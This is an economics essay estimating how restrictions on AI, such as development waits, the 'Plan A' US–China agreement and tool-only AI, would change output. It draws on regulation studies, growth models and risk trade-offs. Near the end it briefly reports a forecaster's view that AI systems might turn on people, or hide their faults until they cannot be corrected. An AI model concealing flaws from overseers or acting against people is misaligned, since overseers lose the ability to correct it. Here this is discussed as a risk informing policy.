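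These cases show that democracies can maintain a restriction for decades when most voters hardly notice its cost. They are weak evidence about whether a restriction on AI that could do most work would last, because none of these past restrictions meant giving up a doubling of national income.

Drug regulation is a closer comparison for rules that require testing before release. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective, in addition to being safe. Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. But the fall may have had other causes, such as a shortage of promising compounds. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). They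 found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain.

If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law roughly halved US research productivity. This estimate is approximate because Britain also tightened its rules in the 1960s. The comparison still shows that a testing requirement can do more than delay products. When tests are expensive, companies abandon some drugs during development, and later researchers can't build on what those projects would have revealed.

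### The accumulated rules of a whole economy

Some economists have tried to measure the effect of all regulation at once. *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth* (Dawson and Seater, 2008) measures federal regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every US federal rule in force. The count rose from 19,335 in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. The paper fits a growth equation to the page count, tax rates and national output, then calculates how the economy would have grown if the page count had stayed at its 1949 level.

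*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2016) used more detailed data from a database called RegData. RegData counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the federal code and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each passage affects. The study combined these counts with data on output and investment in 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, and fitted a model in which rules divert firms' money from improving their products. In the model, the economy would have been nearly 25 percent larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, a difference of about $13,000 per person.

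| Study | Measure of regulation | Period | Estimated loss of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater, 2008 draft | Pages | 1949–2005 | about 1 point a year |
| Dawson and Seater, published in 2013 | Pages | 1949–2005 | about 2 points a year |
| Dawson's update of 2019 | Pages | 1949–2016 | 1.4 points a year |
| Coffey and colleagues | Restrictive words | 1977–2012 | 0.8 points a year |

The first two rows use the same measure and period, but the estimate doubled between the draft and the published article. The results for productivity are just as unstable. *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson 2020) added eleven years of data, and the estimated loss of TFP growth fell from almost 2 percentage points a year to 1. In the original estimate, regulation's drag on productivity eased during the 1970s slowdown, but in the new one it worsened.

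Dawson acknowledges the risk of fitting too complicated an equation to too few observations. The earlier productivity equation had 23 parameters for 57 years of data, while the newer one has 15 for 68 years. He found no sign that changes in productivity growth predicted later changes in regulation, which is some evidence against reverse causation. But many other things changed as regulation grew, including the shift from manufacturing to services, and we can't separate their effects using a single country's history. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) make the same objection in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, saying that such data can be used to identify causes only under strong assumptions.

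The largest estimate is also hard to believe. An extra 2 points of growth a year from 1949 to 2005 would have made the United States about three times as rich in 2005 as it actually was. No large economy with lighter regulation has come close to being that rich.

In Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* (2017), the economist Menzie Chinn criticises the estimate by Coffey and colleagues. He notes that actual output falls significantly below the model's prediction only in 2008, 28 years into the simulation and during a severe recession. He suspects that the model can't reproduce a recession. He adds that equations of this type are sensitive to their assumptions, and that the quality of rules may matter as much as their number. According to The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019),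 the Congressional Research Service has similar doubts about economy-wide estimates, citing "conceptual and methodological hurdles".

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used RegData to test whether more heavily regulated industries had larger falls in new businesses, job creation and job losses. They found no significant relationship, and the decline was just as widespread in lightly regulated industries. This weakens the claim that federal rules slowed growth by keeping new companies out. It doesn't refute Coffey and colleagues, since rules could lower investment without changing how many firms open or close.

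Differences between countries are larger. Coffey and colleagues cite a study in which moving from the worst quarter of countries to the best on business regulation raises growth by 2.3 percentage points a year. That comparison includes places where starting a company is almost impossible. According to Goldschlag and Tabarrok, starting a simple firm in the Dominican Republic once cost 4.6 times the average annual income, compared with 0.5 percent in the United States. Countries with such rules often have other problems too, so the 2.3 points don't measure how much a US rule would lower growth.

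A recent Canadian estimate is much lower. *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025), from Statistics Canada, links the growth of federal rules between 2006 and 2021 to a reduction of 1.7 percentage points in business-sector output growth. If this is the total for the fifteen years, it is about 0.1 points a year. An annual loss of 1.7 points would be implausibly large, because Canada's economy grew by less than 2 percent a year in that period.

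The Canadian study also explains why a count of rules can mislead. The number of federal requirements rose by 37 percent between 2006 and 2021, but an OECD index of how far rules restrict competition in energy, transport and telecommunications fell. Airlines, for example, had to follow more safety and customer-service rules, while new domestic competitors were free to enter the market.

The same problem makes these estimates a poor guide to AI policy. One sentence banning robots from public roads could reduce output more than a thousand pages of rules on how to document a model's training data. The studies also measure how rules affected growth of 2 to 4 percent, so they can't show how much a rule would lower growth in an economy that could otherwise grow by 20 percent.

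### Rules that increase adoption

A rule can raise output if it persuades people to use something they would otherwise avoid. Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggest that health inspections make diners more willing to try small, unfamiliar restaurants. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after Los Angeles County required restaurants to display hygiene grades, customers spent more at those with the best grades, and restaurants improved their hygiene.

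Coffey and colleagues also found that a few industries grew faster under regulation. Some of these gains only transfer money from one group to another. Corn farmers, for example, sold more because the government required ethanol in petrol, but drivers paid for it. Other gains are real, as when cleaner air reduces asthma and workers miss fewer days. GDP includes the output from those extra days of work but not the better health, so even a rule that slows growth can be worthwhile.

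AI could benefit in the same way, because a hospital or bank can't easily test a model for rare but serious errors. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people use AI for 40 percent of the work it affects and save 36 percent, which gives a TFP gain of 2.6 percent by the task formula. If compulsory testing reduced the saving to 34 percent but raised use to 50 percent, the gain would be 3.1 percent. The numbers for testing are invented, and nobody has yet shown that AI rules increase use this much. But the example illustrates how a rule with moderate compliance costs can still raise productivity when distrust is holding adoption back.

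### Restrictions in late 2026

Most restrictions on AI that were in force or under discussion in December 2026 would barely change national growth. On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). These votes have only a small direct effect on growth. Cancelling a project that would have added $4 billion to GDP, after subtracting imports, would lower US output by little more than 0.01 percent, and the company may build elsewhere.

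Opposition would lower growth much more if it spread until companies could not find enough sites or electricity anywhere in the country. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, average growth falls from about 10 to 7 percent a year when investors add capital less readily. National limits on data centres and power stations would also lower growth.

New York City has banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles has announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). These bans hardly affect growth in the near term because pupils produce almost nothing that is counted in GDP. They could affect growth in ten or twenty years if they changed how much children learn, but the evidence on whether AI helps or harms learning is mixed.

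Some laws reserve work for people. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing psychotherapy, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee AI in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. Psychotherapy is too small a part of the economy for the Illinois ban to limit total output, and the European requirement allows companies to automate most of the work. Similar laws covering all of medicine, transport and construction could limit total output.

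Amodei proposed restricting AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his plan, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, and outside experts would test the models. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait would apply to AI research, so it would not directly stop businesses from using existing models. If it delayed AI's economic effects once by 90 days, output would be at most about 1 percent lower in an economy growing 4 percent a year, and about 3 percent lower in one growing 15 percent. Companies would have to wait again before each much stronger model, so the loss of output would grow as development sped up. The power to block training could matter more than the wait, depending on how often the government used it.

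AI companies have also paused voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Even if the pause had stopped all AI-driven growth for eleven days, the loss would have been about 0.1 percent of output in an economy growing by 4 percent a year. At 80 percent growth, the loss would be nearly 2 percent.

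## Estimates of growth under restricted AI

Economists rarely run a restricted and an unrestricted economy through the same model. The most detailed attempt is Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. In its "Tool World", AI only assists people. In its "Agent World", AI can do any job by itself, and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. Sytsma treats the two as the extremes of the range of outcomes, and does not predict either.

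### Tools or autonomous agents

Output in the two economies is

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ω × N))^0.65

K is capital, A is technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω, which ranges from one to ten, is the number of workers each agent can replace. If agents double the effective workforce, output rises by 57 percent before investors add any capital.

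The number of agents depends on computing power. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of output on computing each year, and the price of computing falls by 15 percent a year. Each unit of computing power supports between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents. Starting between 2026 and 2030, agents also copy themselves, so falling prices increase their number even faster. Agents also do research, and each is as productive as one to 20 human researchers. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10 to 90 percent.

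Nobody knows most of these values, and Sytsma labels some of the ranges "pure speculation". He therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain parameter, simulates both economies from 2025 to 2045, and repeats this 1,000 times with draws spread evenly across the ranges.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
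| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 its output is on average about 3.6 times that of Tool World. In about 2 percent of runs Agent World grows slightly more slowly, because computing power supports too few agents.

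A growth gap of 2.6 percentage points makes output only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years. The mean of 3.6 is much higher because Agent World's output is several orders of magnitude larger in a few runs. These results are the least credible, because some runs have thousands of times as many agents as people and the model sets no explicit limit on electricity. The median run is a better guide. In that run, keeping AI as a tool lowers output by about 40 percent by 2045.

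Even this estimate may be too high, because the tools in the model speed up research but don't directly help a nurse, a builder or a clerk to get more done. As a result, Tool World ends up only 3 percent richer than an economy without AI. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI that only assisted workers would still produce roughly two thirds of the gain in output by 2030, whereas in Sytsma's model it produces almost none. Their calculation favours the restriction, since it assumes that AI saves just as much when it assists a worker as when it replaces one.

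Sytsma also finds that growth rises steeply only where agents make up nearly all researchers. By 2045, annual growth is over 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World in economies where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, but little higher where their share is below 25 percent. He concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But governments don't set this share in the model. It is high in runs with enough computing power to support a great many agents, which also work in production. The pattern therefore doesn't show what would happen if a country with plentiful agents kept them out of half its research jobs.

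Sytsma separately estimates the cost of delay by shifting Agent World's path of output by one year and adding up the discounted difference until 2045. With a discount rate of 8 percent, the median value of starting a year earlier is 60 percent of one year's GDP, and the middle 90 percent of runs range from 20 to 380 percent. Each month of delay costs about 5 percent of one year's GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. A single 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposed would therefore cost about 15 percent of one year's GDP, spread over two decades.

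All these figures depend on the assumption that autonomous AI is safe and does what people want. They estimate the growth lost to a restriction but leave out the harm it is mainly meant to prevent.

### A slowdown in which output nearly doubles every year

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a restricted economy that grows much faster than Sytsma's typical unrestricted one. In the scenario, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029 called Plan A, which delays superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) from 2030 to 2040.

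The two governments keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and AI companies must publish their research. Regulators set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it gradually until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Progress then pauses while researchers work on making more capable systems safe. Governments also cap the production of robots and computing power, which may rise no more than fourfold a year, and companies trade permits to produce them.

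AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect governments to adopt it, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. But the project presents the plan's effects as predictions, so its growth figures are a forecast conditional on the plan's adoption.

According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, output grows by about 50 percent in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox report that growth then reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, and US growth stays a little above 80 percent until 2039. The agreement is meant to keep output from more than doubling each year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and most people live on a public dividend.

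According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader below AI Futures Project's announcement, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. The footnote adds that output would grow even more without the limits, but gives no figure. The numbers are consistent only if growth is already very fast before 2032, or if the rest of the world grows faster than the United States. Growth of 50 percent in 2032 and 85 percent in each of the next seven years multiplies output by 111, so a 200-fold rise would also require growth of about 34 percent a year in 2030 and 2031.

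The reasoning depends on full automation. According to Windfall Trust, its two central assumptions are that AI will soon be able to replace human researchers and that work only people can do will contribute almost nothing to output. Kokotajlo expects that, at the level where the plan pauses AI, digital workers will be cheaper and faster than people and will double in number once or twice a year. Once robots can also build robots and chip factories, the argument is the same as Binder's, which is based on physical data. But Binder gets 80 percent growth only if people reinvest all output. Under Plan A, people would also receive a large dividend, so the plan needs better technology than he assumes.

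Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that even a slow version of this future would be faster than most optimists imagine. He says the plan limits growth because a country that expected to fall far behind might start an arms race. If the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, for example, the American economy would become nine times as large relative to China's within a decade. The plan therefore allows AI-driven industry only in zones that all the countries can monitor.

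If unrestricted growth were Alexander's 150 percent a year, limits that held it to 85 percent would leave output 78 percent lower after five years than it would have been without them. Output would still be 22 times its starting level.

### The dispute over robots and permits

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that growth will reach 50 percent in 2032. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces his criticism and answers it point by point. Krier says the economic model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that can replace almost all workers. Before robots and factories could start reproducing themselves, he argues, the robots would have to be reliable, companies would have to reorganise around them, and the law would have to permit them. He also doubts that permit revenue could pay for an income of $1 million a year for every American by 2035.

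The team behind the scenario replies that Krier offers no counterargument and ignores the detailed case they have published for fast adoption. In the comments, a team member suggests that the real disagreement is about technology, arguing that fast growth would follow under any reasonable model if AI fully automated the production of robots and chips, so Krier must doubt that AI will get that far. Another commenter answers that people can expect equally capable AI and still disagree about what it would achieve in the world.

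Growth theory and Binder's data support the reply's claim that growth would be very fast after full automation, but the reply makes a weaker case for the timing. Krier's objection concerns the steps before full automation, and a delay of five or ten years in any of them would make the forecast for 2032 wrong. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in that year, whereas the world has so far built about 100,000 humanoid robots.

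The scenario's permit revenue looks plausible in the first years if the robots exist. At its price of roughly $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. That would cover the dividend of $25,000 a year that begins in 2033 in *Introducing Plan A*.

The same article gives a dividend of $1.6 million in 2035, which is much harder to explain. US output is now about $90,000 per person. Growth of 50 percent in 2032 and 85 percent in each of the next three years would raise it to about $850,000, not counting any growth before 2032. The dividend would then be larger than output per person. The amounts are adjusted for falling prices and the dividend rises with the supply of computing power, so it may not be measured in the same way as GDP. Even so, Krier is right to question the figure.

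Krier also objects that companies would have less reason to develop new algorithms if they had to publish every one. The authors accept this and consider it an advantage, because nobody can undo the discovery of a dangerous algorithm. They add that AI as good as the best human experts would spread quickly enough without further progress. If it spreads more slowly than they expect, the restriction would reduce growth by more than they expect.

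Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thinks the economic argument is weak even if readers accept the technological one. He suggests that readers can dismiss a whole scenario if one of its key premises is plainly absurd. That standard is too strict for a plan with separable parts. Inspecting data centres could reduce risk even if growth never passed 5 percent, although the dividend would require faster growth.

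Windfall Trust reports two more doubts. Cunningham and colleagues modelled the automation of AI research and found that the returns are rising but still too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Davidson worries that if the agreement fails, an uncontrolled race would go much faster than it would have without the plan, because computing power would have kept growing while research on algorithms was held back.

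In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that a breakdown of the agreement should trigger the destruction of all data centres built since the deal. That might restore the earlier balance between the countries, but it would also destroy the AIs that do most of the work in an economy where 8 percent of people have jobs. The forecast that output will nearly double every year assumes that the agreement holds.

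### Slower adoption in a conventional forecast

*The economic impact of AI*, by the forecasting company Oxford Economics, estimates far smaller effects. In its central case, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5 percent over the next decade, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. By 2060, the combined GDP of the G7 countries could be 8 percent higher with faster adoption (the "AI Breakthrough" scenario) and 4 percent lower with slower adoption (the "AI Disappointment" scenario).

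Annual growth is about 0.35 percentage points lower in the disappointment scenario than in the breakthrough scenario. After more than three decades, this leaves output 11 percent lower. In an economy growing by 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would reduce output by almost as much.

In its "AI Disappointment" scenario, Oxford Economics assumes that adoption is slower and stops at a lower level, and that AI is less useful than expected. The scenario is not a forecast of regulation, although a law could slow or limit adoption. The 4 percent loss also includes the effect of less useful AI, so it is probably too large an estimate for rules that only slow adoption.

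### Weighing lost growth against risk

None of these estimates can show whether a restriction is worth its cost, because they leave out the disasters it might prevent. Charles Jones included them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which treats AI as a source of both faster growth and a risk of human extinction. In the simplest version of this trade-off, people should keep using risky AI as long as

g > δ × V,

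where g is the growth rate, δ is the chance of extinction each year, and V is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. Another year of growth raises consumption by g, but it puts the whole value of life at risk with probability δ.

Suppose that AI brings growth of 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and that V, the value of a year of life divided by the consumption in it, starts at six. People should then stop using AI when V reaches ten. V rises as people get richer because extra consumption adds less to an already comfortable life. How fast it rises depends on θ, the preference for steady consumption that also appears in the saving formula.

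If θ is 1, V reaches ten only after about 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If θ is 2, they should stop after less than five years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the accumulated risk is about 4 percent. Faster growth does not change the stopping time much when θ is 2. At 85 percent growth, people should stop after about three and a half years, when they would be almost nine times as rich and would gain little from becoming richer still.

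Jones also argues that medical progress could justify more risk. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but an additional healthy year need not be worth less than the one before. People who would refuse a gamble for higher consumption might therefore accept the same gamble for a much longer life.

Sytsma estimates that the benefits of safety must be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the lost output, depending on attitudes to risk. If the gap in growth continues after 2045, they must be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times one year's GDP.

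Those sums are small compared with the value of the lives at stake. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which comes to about 110 years of GDP for 340 million Americans. A restriction that costs 2.8 years of GDP is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 2.5 percentage points. At the highest estimate, 7.7 years, it would have to lower the chance by at least 7 points. This counts only Americans alive today. Including other countries or future generations would justify a restriction that reduced the risk by much less.

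People who disagree about restrictions may thus disagree more about the danger than about growth. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even with Plan A. Given these estimates, almost any loss of output would be worth accepting to reduce the risk. Someone who thinks a restriction would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points should be willing to give up only about 0.1 years of GDP for it.

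In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a less extreme choice, in which society can adopt a new technology gradually and learn about its dangers along the way. Their main condition is that mistakes are hard to reverse, which makes waiting for information valuable.

In a hypothetical example, a technology would raise output by half but has a 10 percent chance of causing damage worth twenty years of output once the whole economy depends on it. Adopting it gradually, starting with a two-year trial in a few industries, would reveal whether it is dangerous. The two-year delay would forgo gains worth one year of output, but the trial would prevent an expected loss of two years of output. With these numbers, gradual adoption is better if the chance of disaster is above 5 percent.

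Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity. In the example, doubling both the gain and the damage leaves the 5 percent threshold unchanged, so a larger benefit doesn't justify faster adoption when the damage grows in proportion.

Their argument works only if people learn something while they wait. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI system might hide its faults until nobody can correct them. If so, a trial in a few industries would not reveal the faults, and delay would be useful only if researchers spent the time finding better ways to examine AI systems.

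### How the unrestricted forecast determines the cost

The table shows how much output each comparison implies a restriction would cost.

| Comparison | Less restricted | More restricted | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, US in 2030: AI replaces or only assists workers | +32% | +21% | 8% |
| Oxford Economics, G7 in 2060: fast or slow adoption | +8% | −4% | 11% |
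| Sytsma, median run, 2045: agents or tools | 4.6% a year | 2.0% a year | 40% |
| Sytsma, mean output, 2045: agents or tools | 3.68 times | 1.03 times | 72% |

The restrictions differ, and so does the growth that AI would bring without them. The next table keeps the restriction the same, assuming that it removes half of the growth that AI adds and that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

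| Growth without the restriction | Growth with it | Output lost after 20 years | Restricted output after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5% | 9% | 1.6 |
| 6% | 4% | 32% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 6% | 52% | 3.2 |
| 30% | 16% | 90% | 19 |

The same rule reduces output by 9 percent in one economy and by 90 percent in another, compared with the unrestricted path. But the economy that loses 90 percent still ends up far richer than the one that loses 9 percent. Living standards can therefore rise rapidly even when a rule keeps output far below its unrestricted path.

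This also explains how Plan A can count as a slowdown. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth assumes no such agreement, while the AI Futures Project expects about 85 percent with one. Kokotajlo says that even if AI were frozen at its 2026 abilities, it would transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Aghion and Bunel's comparison with the computer boom after 1995 suggests that a change of that size might add about 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

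If the economy grows slowly, some of Plan A's restrictions would cost almost nothing. In an economy growing by 5 percent a year, robot production is unlikely to quadruple every year for long, so the cap would rarely limit it. Plan A estimates that monitoring hardware would add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The limit on AI's abilities and the duty to publish research would cost more, and both would apply however slowly the economy grew.
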